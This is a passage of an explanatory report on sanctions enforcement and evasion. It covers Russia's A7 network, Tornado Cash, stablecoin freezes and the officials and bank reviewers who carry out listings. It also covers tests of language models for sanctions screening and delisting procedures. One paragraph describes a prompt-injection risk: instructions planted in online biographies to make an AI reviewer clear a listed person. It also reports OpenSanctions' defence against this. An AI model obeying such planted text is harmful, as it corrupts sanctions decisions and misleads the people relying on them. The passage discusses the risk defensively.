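Meduza's *For Russia's sanctions-busting A7 payment service* (2026) summarises two investigations of the company. The Russian outlet Proekt obtained A7's client list and found at least 25 companies already under American and EU sanctions, five of which make or supply combat drones. An anonymous businessman told Proekt that A7 handles about 15% of Russia's cross-border transfers, and the company claims 19%. Russia's goods trade is worth roughly $700 billion a year, so 15% of it would be about $105 billion.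 That is at least compatible with the A7 operators' claim that over $90 billion passed through the network in 2025.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found from internal documents that A7's transfers start with bags of cash at Moscow markets, at least 58 tonnes of it in the busiest month. That much cash would be worth 290 billion roubles, or about $3.5 billion, if it were all in 5,000-rouble notes, the largest Russia prints, which weigh about a gram each. It would be worth less if it included smaller notes. *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow* (Rowley and Baghdasaryan, 2026) describes the trade at Sadovod, a 160-acre market of clothing, jewellery and appliance booths.

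Cash avoids screening because, unlike a bank transfer, it doesn't carry the names of both parties. Abroad, A7 uses shell companies that it calls "sub-agents". A supplier's bank in a third country receives a payment from a small firm that is on no list, so its filter finds no match.

For more than a year, American listings covered only part of this network. The US listed A7 in August 2025, but most of its affiliates remained unlisted and the payments continued, according to bne IntelliNews' *Cryptocurrency A7A5 powers a major sanctions evasion scheme*. In October 2026 the US Treasury designated A7 a significant transnational criminal organisation. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) also reports that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, proposed banning certain transfers that involve the sub-agents. If FinCEN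 adopts the ban, American banks will have to look for companies that behave like sub-agents as well as for listed names, which is much closer to money-laundering detection than to name screening.

### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

Crypto-assets are units of value on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain. People can send them without a bank, but anyone can see which address paid which. Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, hides that link. Users each deposit the same amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a common pool and later withdraw it to a new address. If 1,000 people have deposits in the pool, an observer guessing at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right depositor.

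OFAC listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, alleging that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. The developers had made its programs unchangeable in 2020, so not even they could switch them off. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) treated the listing as a natural experiment in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and tracked what followed until December 2023.

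Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%, and use stayed low. The main websites for reaching the programs went offline, and some exchanges blocked transfers involving the listed addresses. Yet the total value in most pools, though not the one for 100-ether deposits, later rose above its average before the listing. The comparison probably exaggerates that rise, because the earlier average includes the months when the pools were still filling up. Fewer new users were also arriving, so the programs still concealed transfers, but less effectively than before.

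The study also found that twelve builders, the firms that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks, built about 79% of all blocks. A few companies could therefore have shut Tornado Cash out. At first they did not, and the share of blocks containing its transactions generally grew. Those blocks earned lower fees on average, which suggests the builders did not include the transactions for profit.

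In August 2023 a federal judge in Texas upheld the listing of Tornado Cash against a challenge by six Ethereum users. Several large block builders then stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. The legal certainty changed the builders' behaviour more than the listing had. Two builders accounted for over half of the blocks that still included these transactions, so the network's resistance to sanctions relied on very few companies.

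On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans reversed the ruling. The 1977 emergency powers law lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest, and the court held that unchangeable programs are not property, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025. The court's reasoning protects only software that nobody controls, and most crypto-assets that people use for payments have an owner who can be given orders.

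### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

Stablecoins are crypto-assets that keep a fixed value against a currency, usually because the issuer holds matching reserves. Most large issuers write a blocking function into the token's program. When the issuer adds an address to its block list, the program blocks all transfers from that address, wherever the holder lives and without a bank taking part. Some issuers can also destroy the blocked tokens and create new ones at another address.

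Screening cryptocurrency addresses is faster than screening names in a bank. OFAC publishes some listed people's addresses on the SDN list, and software can match them exactly, so it needs no similarity threshold and doesn't flag innocent customers with similar names. But a person can create a new address for free in seconds, and nothing visibly connects it to the old one until an investigator finds the link.

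The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires companies that issue payment stablecoins in the US to be technically able to obey official orders to seize, freeze, destroy or stop the transfer of their tokens. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a rule proposed in April, would add detailed requirements for issuers' sanctions programmes. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *Stablecoin Issuers as Banks*, the duty to block would cover tokens that pass between third parties as well as those that the issuer sells or redeems itself.

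In June 2026 American regulators proposed that stablecoin issuers identify only their direct customers, and rejected checks on every holder as unfeasible (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). An issuer therefore can't identify a listed man who buys tokens from an acquaintance until someone supplies his address. An August proposal would extend liability under the Act to exchanges, which do know their customers, but it raises new questions about stablecoins from foreign issuers, according to Sanneh's *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (2026).

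The Act's basic duties will bind issuers from 18 January 2027, but the detailed sanctions rules will not apply until late 2027 at the earliest. A rule on reserves, redemption and supervision from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, takes effect on the same day as the Act but leaves sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The April proposal would start to apply only 12 months after its final version appears, as Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act* (2026) explains.

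The largest stablecoin, USDT, is issued by a foreign company, Tether, which is based in El Salvador. Tether still has strong reasons to cooperate with Washington because it keeps most of its reserves in US government debt. In July 2025, stablecoins pegged to the dollar made up more than 99% of the value of all stablecoins, which gives Washington leverage over issuers much like the leverage it has over foreign banks through correspondent accounts.

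### A rouble token with its own issuer

Garantex, a Russian crypto exchange, shows both the strength and the limits of that leverage. The US listed it in 2022, but it kept operating. In March 2025 American and European police seized its servers and froze over $26 million, according to *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* (2026) from the Polish think tank PISM, and Tether blocked its wallets. The US Treasury says Garantex then moved its business to Grinex, a new exchange in Kyrgyzstan, according to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025). OFAC did not list Grinex until August 2025, so for five months a bank that screened for Garantex would not have flagged Grinex.

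The replacement also had a token that Tether could not block. A7A5 is a stablecoin tied to the rouble, issued by the Kyrgyz company Old Vector and backed by reserves at Promsvyazbank. After the US listed Grinex, the people behind A7A5 destroyed and reissued more than 80% of the supply, according to a *Financial Times* analysis reported in crypto.news' *Russia-backed A7A5 stablecoin moved over $6B despite US sanctions*. Whoever runs a token's program can freeze and reissue the tokens. American regulators want issuers to use this power against listed people, but here an issuer used it to move money out of wallets linked to listed people or firms.

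Estimates of the token's use vary widely. DL News' *How a Russian stablecoin drove a 400% surge in sanction-dodging crypto activity* (2026) and Whale Alert's *Ruble stablecoin A7A5 used as parallel on-chain system for sanctioned entities* (2026) report figures from TRM Labs, a firm that traces crypto payments. EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026) gives two later totals.

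| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $39 billion | Sanctions-related flows tied to A7's wallets, 2025 | TRM Labs, in Whale Alert |
| Over $72 billion | All A7A5 transactions, 2025 | TRM Labs, in DL News |
| About $140 billion | A7A5 turnover since its launch | Promsvyazbank's chairman, in EconoTimes |
| At least $179.1 billion | A7A5 transactions, February 2025 to June 2026 | FinCEN, in EconoTimes |

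PISM puts sanctions-related crypto activity in 2025 at $158 billion, most of it Russian. PISM probably misread the figure, since Whale Alert reports that TRM's total for all illicit crypto was $158 billion.

None of these totals measures the trade that escaped sanctions. A million dollars that passes through ten wallets before reaching a supplier adds ten million to turnover, and the operators benefit from large numbers. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, also questions what the transfers represent.

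Trading in A7A5 then fell by 96% by July 2026, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026), which attributes the fall to the sanctions. Traders need to turn the token into something that foreign suppliers accept, often USDT, which Tether can freeze. RUSI's *A7A5*, a podcast from October 2026, describes the token as a bridge from roubles to USDT and concludes that enforcement can restrict the supply of money in these networks but that they adapt rapidly. A7's bags of cash also suggest adaptation, since the company was still considered worth listing again months after trading in its token had collapsed.

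### Who escapes more easily?

States have the clearest advantage in getting around the cut-off. Russia could found a payment company, back it with a state bank and find a friendly jurisdiction for its token. No private person can do that, though 25 listed companies bought the service. Advance warning, lawyers, trusts and property in several countries give rich owners a smaller advantage. In March 2022 two of Abramovich's yachts sailed to Turkey, which had imposed no sanctions. OFAC negotiated with Deripaska because aluminium buyers depended on his companies, whereas Hohler, the Slovenian judge, learned the day after she was listed that her bank was closing her account.

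But being large and well known also makes a target easier to hit. The roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves that the allies immobilised in 2022 is still by far the largest sum that any government has lost to sanctions, and A7 has done nothing to release it. The routes above mostly protect future payments and seldom recover a balance that a Western institution has already frozen. Wealth did not protect Mikhail Fridman either. He was living in London when Britain listed him, and in 2023 the High Court upheld OFSI's refusal to license payments for some of the staff and services at his mansion.

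A salaried person has little wealth to freeze but depends on next month's pay, which usually arrives through a single bank account, so losing that account is more urgent than it would be for someone with assets in Dubai. The cheap alternatives are cash, a relative's account or a friend who pays the bills. They can work for small sums, but they put the helper at risk. Anyone in the EU who pays Hüseyin Doğru's rent without permission could face prosecution, whereas the judges' friends in Europe may lawfully help if their own banks do not object.

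The comparison between rich and ordinary people rests on individual cases, which are skewed in both directions. Investigators look for large networks, and public blockchains make the biggest ones easy to measure, so small evasion by people with one account is probably undercounted. Wealthy owners whose trusts worked are also missing from the evidence. The advantage of states is much better documented. Even with it, Russian importers now pay intermediaries, carry cash across Moscow and rely on a man convicted of fraud to make payments that a bank once made for them.

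## Which people does the system still need, and which of them could AI replace?

Before the banks freeze the money of Yevgeny Grelkov, the invented customer with one American and one British account, officials in Washington have to propose and approve his name, a data vendor usually passes it on, and a reviewer at each bank has to decide whether he is the man on the list. Some of these people may think the listing is wrong. Whether their opinion matters depends largely on how easily a colleague or software could do their part instead.

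### How many people work on one name

An American listing usually begins with an investigator in OFAC's Office of Global Targeting. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024), the investigator writes an evidentiary memorandum, which must give "reason to believe" that the target meets the legal criteria. OFAC's managers and lawyers review it, and officials at the Justice and State Departments usually do too. Staff from several agencies also meet at the National Security Council to discuss whether listing a possible target would help American policy and what else it might damage. OFAC's director then signs a blocking memorandum, although the Treasury Secretary sometimes gives the final approval.

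OFAC is part of the Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, which had the equivalent of 559 full-time staff in 2021 and has a budget for 709 in 2026, according to U.S. Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. These totals leave out posts funded by the emergency budget for Ukraine, which may partly explain why Axios' *Scoop* (2025) gives a figure of over 1,000. The totals also include intelligence analysts and policy officials outside OFAC, so OFAC itself probably has a few hundred staff.

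OFAC has struggled to fill its posts. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found in 2020 that OFAC's budget had grown by 58% between 2014 and 2019, yet between 6% and 26% of its authorised posts were vacant. OFAC blamed slow security clearances and competition from other employers. Arab News' *US agency overseeing sanctions faces brain drain, added work* counted at least 25 compliance officers, lawyers and others who had left OFAC since 2011 for companies such as HSBC and PayPal.

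Banks employ far more people. While American prosecutors were investigating HSBC, its US subsidiary raised its anti-money-laundering staff from 92 in January 2010 to about 880 in May 2012, which is more people than OFAC's parent office has today. The Dutch banking association has said that about 13,000 people check customers and payments at the country's banks. Most of these employees look for money laundering, and banks seldom publish how many review sanctions alerts.

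OFAC can manage with so few people because banks do most of the enforcement. *The State of OFAC Sanctions Enforcement in 2025-26* (Carey, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) counts only 14 OFAC enforcement actions in 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Financial Sanctions and Economic Coercion United States and Canada* attributes the years that can pass between a violation and a penalty to a shortage of enforcement staff. But fear of a penalty like BNP Paribas's $9 billion makes banks comply without direct supervision.

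The table follows one name from proposal to freeze. The numbers are rough estimates based on the procedures described so far.

| Who | People per name | What one refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC investigators | 1 to 5 | Delays the file until a colleague takes it over |
| Managers, lawyers and officials who approve it | 10 to 20 | Can stop the listing if superiors accept the objection |
| Data vendor's staff | 0 to 3 | Leaves every client without the name until someone notices |
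| Reviewers at a bank that holds an account | 2 to 4 | Delays one bank's decision |
| That bank's lawyers and compliance managers | 1 to 5 | Can keep a customer whom only a foreign authority has listed |

For a man with two accounts, the total is about 17 to 46 people. Thousands of other institutions load his name, but nobody there has to think about him unless he turns up.

### What an official can do

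Officials stop some listings. The Treasury Office of Inspector General reviewed 81 OFAC decisions from July 2017 to April 2018, of which 12 concerned requests to leave the list. Of the other 69, 44 led to a listing and 25 (36%) did not. The auditors do not give the reasons, and some of the 25 may have failed because the policy changed or the evidence was thin, not because anyone objected on principle. Even so, a process that drops more than a third of its cases gives a sceptical lawyer room to object.

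Everyone in the approval chain must agree before a name is listed. If six people must approve a name and each would block a wrongful listing one time in ten, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. This assumes that they decide independently, which is optimistic because they work for the same government, and a minister who wants a name on the list can overrule a reluctant official or give the file to someone else.

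An administration can sideline an official who resists, as happened in another part of the Treasury in January 2025. David Lebryk, the career official responsible for the government's payment systems, resisted giving Elon Musk's team access to them. The administration put him on leave, and he retired. Within days Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had approved the access.

An official can also leak documents. Natalie Edwards, an adviser at FinCEN, began giving a journalist confidential reports from banks in 2017. The reports led to worldwide news coverage of how large banks handled suspicious money, and a judge sentenced her to six months in prison in 2021. A leaked memorandum might expose a weak case against a listed person, but the freeze would stay in force until an authority or a court lifted it.

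Officials inside a government can also resist removing a listing. In March 2019 President Trump announced on Twitter that he had ordered the withdrawal of new sanctions on North Korea. Bloomberg reported that he had meant the previous day's listing of two Chinese shipping companies and that officials had talked him out of withdrawing it, and the companies stayed on the list.

In the EU, a government's refusal is much more powerful than an individual's. Hungary kept Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, out of the June 2022 sanctions package by withholding its consent, which no other government could give in its place.

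### Why one bank employee's refusal seldom matters

A reviewer at Grelkov's British bank who thinks the government listed Grelkov unjustly won't necessarily help him by working slowly. If the bank blocks accounts as soon as an alert appears, as Wise now does, a slow review only delays the release of innocent customers' accounts. Passing the alert to a colleague or resigning leaves the decision with someone else.

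The reviewer could instead mark the match as false and leave the account open. A reviewer at Bank of Scotland did much the same by mistake, and the bank still restricted the account four days later. A deliberate false clearance might last longer at a bank with weaker controls. But any transfer to another bank would also pass through the receiving bank's filter. If reviewers at both banks had a one-in-ten chance of letting a true match through, only one payment in a hundred would arrive.

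The reviewer would also risk more than a job, since deliberately making funds available to a listed person can lead to prison. There is no known, well-documented case of a reviewer deliberately clearing a true match in protest.

Whole banks have refused to apply sanctions, though for profit. For years, staff at BNP Paribas removed the names of clients under American sanctions from payment messages so that filters in New York would not stop them. One dissenter could not have kept this going, because it depended on managers allowing it and colleagues cooperating.

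A vendor's data team has more leverage than a reviewer, because a missing record affects every client that buys the feed. The omission may also go unnoticed at first. When the FCA tested British firms, some of their systems raised no alert for names on the official list. However, large banks can compare the feed with the government's own file, and a vendor that left names out on purpose would soon lose its customers.

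Lawyers and compliance managers have the most room to refuse. A compliance director who had insisted on keeping Beti Hohler, the Slovenian judge, as a customer would have broken no European law and could have made her life much easier. Such a refusal depends on a few senior people at each bank, whose superiors have to accept the risk of American retaliation.

Police officers ordered to make an arrest have to find the suspect and go there, usually in a group, and the suspect can argue, run or attract a crowd. A bank reviewer, by contrast, sees a name, a date of birth and perhaps a passport scan, and never meets the person. If the officers refuse to make the arrest, the suspect stays free until others arrive, and everyone present can see what has happened. An officer who refuses usually risks discipline or dismissal rather than prison.

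Canadian authorities used both physical and financial enforcement against the Ottawa protests of 2022. Towing companies that worked for the city refused to remove the protesters' lorries, and the emergency measures included a power to compel them. Clearing the streets took hundreds of police officers, and tow-truck drivers worked with their company names covered. Banks had started freezing accounts before that operation began on 18 February. No bank is known to have refused, and bank employees did not have to confront protesters in the street.

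### What the Federal Reserve researchers tested

Most of the people in the chain work at banks, and most of their alerts are false, so better matching could remove much of their work. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compare names better than standard software. Allen and Hatfield work at the Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank's governing body, which does not necessarily share their conclusions.

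The researchers took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four others: an identical copy, one chosen at random, a close variation that still meant the same organisation or place, and a close variation that did not. For "Havin Bank Limited", "Havin Bank Ltd" was a true match and "Haven Banking Co." a false one. The researchers used the model GPT-4o to write the close variations and checked them by hand. This produced 2,756 pairs.

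They then tested models from Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral and Amazon's Nova families. Each model received instructions and a few worked examples, and scored every pair from 0 to 100. They compared the models with standard methods, including Jaro-Winkler, the formula behind the Grelkov scores earlier, and Levenshtein distance, which counts how many characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. The strongest standard method first cleaned up common abbreviations, such as "Ltd" for "Limited", and then chose one of several formulas based on the names' length.

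The larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the strongest standard method and found 11% more true matches, averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95. Smaller and cheaper models cut false positives by 80% and found just as many true matches. Compared with standard methods without the data clean-up, the larger models found 40% more true matches. Cleaning the data therefore closed much of the gap in true matches without any AI, but it did almost nothing to close the gap in false positives.

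The models did better because they gave most pairs a score near 0 or near 100. The standard methods often gave close variations high scores whether or not they were true matches, so a bank that raised its threshold to avoid false alerts would also miss true matches. Changing the threshold hardly affected the models' results.

The larger models took an average of about 180 seconds to make 400 comparisons, roughly 25,700 times as long as the standard methods, which took about seven milliseconds. A bank checking 10 million customers against 400 new names would need to make 4 billion comparisons. A standard method would take about 19 hours on one ordinary processor, or less if the bank split the work across many, while a larger model handling one pair at a time would take about 57 years.

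Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a tiered system, which they call a cascade:

1. If the two strings are identical, the software counts them as a match.
2. If not, the strongest standard method scores them. Below 45 it rules the pair out, and above 98 it accepts the match.
3. A language model judges only the pairs in between.

All three spellings in the Grelkov example would go to the model, since their standard scores would be roughly 97, 90 and 76. A model might well identify Zhenya as a short form of Yevgeny, which no character-counting formula can do.

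The cascade cut the larger models' average time from 180 to 99 seconds with no loss of accuracy. With the fastest large model, it took 49 seconds, which is still about an eighth of a second per pair. The researchers conclude that payments will need a tiered system, while banks could use models more freely for slower work such as opening accounts.

The 92% is hard to apply to a real bank for several reasons. The test left out individuals' names because phonetic spellings were beyond its scope. The names and addresses came from ten countries whose main languages all use the Latin alphabet, including the US, France and Germany. OFAC's lists draw most heavily on names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, where transliteration causes the most trouble. The researchers also chose the limits of 45 and 98 based on results from their own data, so another set of names might need different limits.

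The pairs were also artificial. Half of them were true matches, whereas *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (Kim and Yang, 2024) reports that more than 90% of alerts in practice are false positives. Many of those false alerts concern people who share a listed person's name, and no model can tell the two people apart from the name alone.

Kim and Yang tested an older form of language processing, with less encouraging results. Their prototype found more listed people than the usual software but also raised more false alerts. The two experiments used different technology and data, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a bank can't assume that every kind of language processing will shrink its queue of alerts.

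### One busy day, with and without the model

Britain added 386 people to its list on 11 March 2022. The following example uses a similar number, 400, and a large bank. The daily payment volume comes from Kim and Yang, who give over 200,000 for global banks. The rest are assumptions:

- The bank has 10 million customers.
- Each new name, with its aliases, flags five customers who are not listed, which makes 2,000 false alerts.
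- One payment in 2,000 raises a false alert because of the new names, which makes another 100.
- Standard matching finds ten customers who really are on the list, and the model finds 11% more, or about 11.
- A reviewer needs 15 minutes for a false alert and two hours for a genuine match.
- A reviewer works seven hours a day, enough for 28 false alerts.

| | Standard matching | With the study's improvement |
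|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 2,100 | 168 |
| Reviewers for false alerts | 75 | 6 |
| Genuine matches found | 10 | 11 |
| Reviewers for genuine matches | 3 | 3 |
| **Reviewers needed that day** | **78** | **9** |

Checking the new names would take 78 reviewers a day with standard matching and nine with the model, on top of the usual work. If the bank could spare only ten reviewers, clearing the queue would take almost eight working days with standard matching and less than one with the model. If the bank blocks every flagged account until someone reviews it, about 2,000 people who are not listed would lose access with standard matching, some for more than a week. With the model, about 160 would lose it for up to a day.

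The result depends heavily on how well the 92% figure applies to the bank's alerts. Suppose half of the false alerts come from customers whose names are identical to listed ones, and the model can't resolve any of those alerts. Then 1,134 false alerts remain, and the bank needs about 44 reviewers, still well below 78.

Most of the delay at Wise came from staff handling, so comparing names faster would have saved very little time. Removing false alerts from the queue could have saved days, because specialists would have had fewer alerts to handle besides the listed person's.

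### What banks and vendors run in 2026

After 2022, many banks dealt with extra alerts by hiring staff or paying outside firms to review them, according to RegTech Analyst's *How AI Agents are reshaping security and financial crime compliance operations*. Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate data and screening software, says one of the world's largest banks had to choose between doubling its staff and risking missed matches. It cites industry estimates that analysts spend 90% to 95% of their time on false positives.

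Vendors now sell AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, to investigate alerts. SymphonyAI's *90% reduction in manual effort* (2026) describes a trial at a major American financial institution where investigators had checked transactions, company backgrounds, old records and the web by hand for each alert. According to RegTech Analyst's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%*, the agents dismissed 99% of false positives and agreed with the investigators more than 98% of the time.

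The 98% agreement rate doesn't show how many genuine matches the agents dismissed, which a bank needs to know. If 95 out of 100 alerts are false, a program that dismissed every alert without reading it would agree with a competent investigator 95% of the time. In the example above, where 2,100 out of 2,110 alerts are false, it would agree more than 99% of the time and miss every listed customer.

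The speed is more informative. Fifty agents handled more than 300 alerts an hour, or about one every ten minutes per agent, which is not much faster than the reviewers in the example. But a bank can start 50 agents for an afternoon and then switch them off. At that rate they would clear the 2,100 false alerts in seven hours, and the bank would not need to find 75 trained people on the day of the listing.

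A bank may keep its reviewers and use AI only to send them fewer alerts. One of Spain's ten largest banks cut its false positives by 91.8%, according to RegTech Analyst's *SymphonyAI helps Spanish bank transform sanctions screening*. That is close to the Federal Reserve study's figure, but the two figures measure different things, and this one comes from a company promoting its product.

In a report to Congress, the U.S. Treasury (2026) noted that compliance staff have used language models to automate sanctions checks and shorten investigations, and promised to promote such tools. Adoption still seems uneven. OpenSanctions, which sells data to compliance teams and sees their questions, wrote in 2026 that most of these teams were still deciding whether to use language models.

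OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* also describes how the company uses AI to decide whether records from different lists in its own data refer to the same person. Standard software finds likely pairs, and one model then judges each pair as an analyst would. A second model, acting as a senior reviewer, looks for reasons to reject the first model's decision. If the two models' decisions differ, a person decides. Staff used to judge uncertain pairs by hand and never got to many of them.

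In one case, the first model recommended merging two records that gave the same name, birth month and ethnicity for a Chinese politician. The second rejected the merger because one record listed him in Ningxia's delegation to the national legislature and the other in Gansu's. Models can also make basic mistakes, and have had trouble recognising that a defence minister could later become prime minister. A wrong merger could do more harm than a wrong answer at one bank, because the combined record might attach sanctions to someone who is not listed and reach every customer who buys the data.

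AI reviewers also give listed people something new to manipulate. OpenSanctions expects that someone will eventually plant instructions for AI in an online biography, for example by adding a sentence that clears a minister of money laundering. A human reviewer would probably ignore or distrust such a sentence. The company therefore relies mainly on official sources and keeps a link to each one so that a person can check the decision later.

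Many compliance jobs are likely to disappear, but the evidence so far is about banks in general and does not show how many sanctions reviewers will lose their jobs. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO announced in November 2025 that it would cut about 5,200 full-time posts by 2028, roughly a fifth of its staff. Morgan Stanley analysts have estimated that European banks could cut over 200,000 jobs by 2030 and named compliance among the exposed areas. The first to lose work may be contractors hired for busy periods, who rarely appear in banks' staffing figures.

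### Does AI choose the targets?

The public evidence suggests that people still choose whom the US lists. Treasury privacy reviews require officials to declare whether a computer system uses AI. For the systems OFAC uses to keep its cases and publish its lists, they ticked "None of the above" in January 2026 and again in March, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2026). OFAC staff still research the targets and assemble the evidence.

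The declaration covers only those systems. In February 2026 the department completed a separate review of ChatGPT for employee use (U.S. Treasury, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise*, 2026). *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025) lists models that search financial transactions for signs of sanctions evasion among the department's current and planned uses. An investigator could therefore begin with a lead that a model found, even though the case system contains no AI. Whether this has led to a listing is not public.

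Software already helps document some targets. GovCon Wire's *Treasury seeks info on online blockchain transaction tracking tools* reports that OFAC's targeting office looked for one or two programs that trace crypto payments and group addresses that probably belong to the same owner. OFAC wanted each program for only five users, with results good enough to serve as legal evidence for a listing. Such software lets a few people trace far more payments than they could by hand.

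OFAC is also replacing its case system with STARS, which it began developing in April 2025 and plans to complete in stages over three years. The U.S. Treasury has asked Congress for $3.7 million a year for the project, saying that the annual rate of new sanctions has risen by more than 1,000% since 2001 and the old system can't keep up. STARS is meant to include "AI-enabled workflows" and to make targeting faster and more accurate. The Treasury does not explain in its budget request what the AI would do.

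The most obvious tasks for AI to take over are collecting evidence and drafting the memorandum, which probably take up most of an investigator's time. AI could also check for missing documents. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that officials had properly approved the decisions it reviewed, but that several files lacked signatures or required documents. Software that found such gaps would help careful lawyers and hurried investigators alike.

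It would be much harder to replace the people who approve a listing, because the legal authority passes from the president through the Treasury Secretary to OFAC's director, and a person has to exercise it. But AI could send the director many more finished files. If each takes an hour to read properly, the director can read about 1,800 in a working year, roughly the number of new names CNAS counted in 2025 (1,764). One file can cover several names, which leaves some slack, but the director also has other duties. If there were more files than the director had time to read, the Treasury would have to let more people sign or accept that the director approves files without reading them in full.

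## Which safeguards can stop or reverse a listing, and how long do they take?

US officials carry out all the checks before a listing. Grelkov, the invented customer, has no part in them, and nobody outside the government reads his file before his two banks block him. Judges, licensing staff and friendly governments can help him only afterwards, when he may already be short of money for rent and a lawyer.

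### Before the name appears

OFAC needs "reason to believe" that someone meets the criteria for a listing, and a British minister needs reasonable grounds to suspect it. EU sanctions rules describe who can be a target but don't say how much proof the Council must have, so EU judges have set the standard, which since 2013 has been a "sufficiently solid factual basis". The Council often relies on press articles and company records, partly because governments are reluctant to show their intelligence to a court.

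The UN adds a proposed name to its al-Qaeda and Islamic State list unless one of the Security Council's 15 members objects within ten working days. A member that wants more time can put the request on hold for months.

Review by other departments stops some American listings. But much of that review considers whether a listing would serve American policy, which does little to protect an obscure target when the evidence against him is weak.

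The EU's unanimity rule is the hardest of these checks to get around, but it mostly protects people whose listing at least one of the 27 governments is willing to block. Hungary blocked the listing of Patriarch Kirill, whereas no government blocked that of Hüseyin Doğru, a Berlin journalist.

### Reasons, wind-down periods and licences

The EU publishes its reasons for each listing, and Britain gives a short statement of reasons. OFAC usually cites the legal ground and issues a press release. However, it can keep the evidence classified and show it to a judge but not to the listed person.

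None of these authorities warns people before listing them, and courts accept this because a warning would give people time to empty their accounts. In a 2011 case involving the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, the EU Court of Justice held that the Council may skip the warning only for the first listing. Before it renews a listing on new evidence, it must send that evidence to the person and consider the reply.

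Wind-down periods help a listed person's business partners more than the listed person. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) let companies end their dealings with the two Court officials listed on 18 August, but any payment to them had to go into a blocked, interest-bearing account. An American publisher could have ended a book contract with Judge Akane under the license, but she could not have spent the royalties.

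A listed person needs a licence to pay for daily life. EU rules let national authorities release money for basic needs, taxes, insurance and reasonable legal fees, and British rules are similar. The authority decides how much is reasonable, which is why the Bundesbank set Doğru's monthly allowance. A licence only permits what the law would otherwise forbid, so it cannot make a bank reopen an account it chose to close out of caution.

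American lawyers may represent the Court's officials in American proceedings under a standing general licence, but paying them out of blocked money normally takes separate permission. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative, the judges' legal team relies on this general licence. Other people who work with a listed person may need their own licence. OFAC granted one to the Association of International Criminal Law Prosecutors, which had applied on 7 April 2025. That licence, *License No. ICC-EO14203-1370890-1*, expires on 30 June 2027.

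### Asking the authority to change its mind

Anyone on the SDN list can petition OFAC for removal without a lawyer or a fee. They can argue that OFAC got the facts wrong or that circumstances have changed, for instance because they sold a company or resigned from a post. OFAC normally aims to send its first questions within 90 days, but it has no deadline for a decision. It publishes the names it removes but not the number of petitions it rejects, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

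A British minister must review a listing if the person asks, and a court can then review the minister's decision. In 2022, Parliament abolished the duty to re-examine all listings every three years, in the same Act that created the urgent procedure. Removal sometimes follows a public change of position. Britain listed the banker Oleg Tinkov in March 2022 and removed him 16 months later, after he condemned the war in Ukraine and sold his stake in the bank he founded.

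The EU's Russia listings lapse every six months unless all 27 governments agree to extend them. Governments have used this safeguard mainly for bargaining. In March 2025 Hungary threatened to block the renewal, and the Council dropped several people to secure Hungary's vote, including the fertiliser billionaire Vyacheslav Kantor and Russia's sports minister. In the US, the president alone decides each year whether to renew the national emergency behind a sanctions programme, and individual listings have no end date.

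The UN has the most independent procedure for delisting. Since 2010, people on the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State, have been able to apply to an Ombudsperson, who gathers information from governments, talks to the applicant and makes a recommendation. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the full Security Council. Removal usually requires every member to agree, so this procedure prevents a single government from keeping a name on the list simply by withholding consent.

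The UN Ombudsperson, who reviews removal requests from people on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, typically takes about a year per case. The office had completed around 90 cases by the early 2020s, and roughly seven in ten ended in removal. People with little chance of success may not apply, so the rate for everyone on the list would probably be lower. The office depends on one person, and the post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017. People on the UN's other lists have only a contact point that passes their requests to governments, which must generally all agree to a removal.

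The first Ombudsperson was Kimberly Prost, the Canadian judge whom the US listed in 2025. The people removed from the UN list after her review include Yassin Kadi, whose lawsuits established the extent of European courts' power over listings.

### Kadi, Fridman and Shvidler

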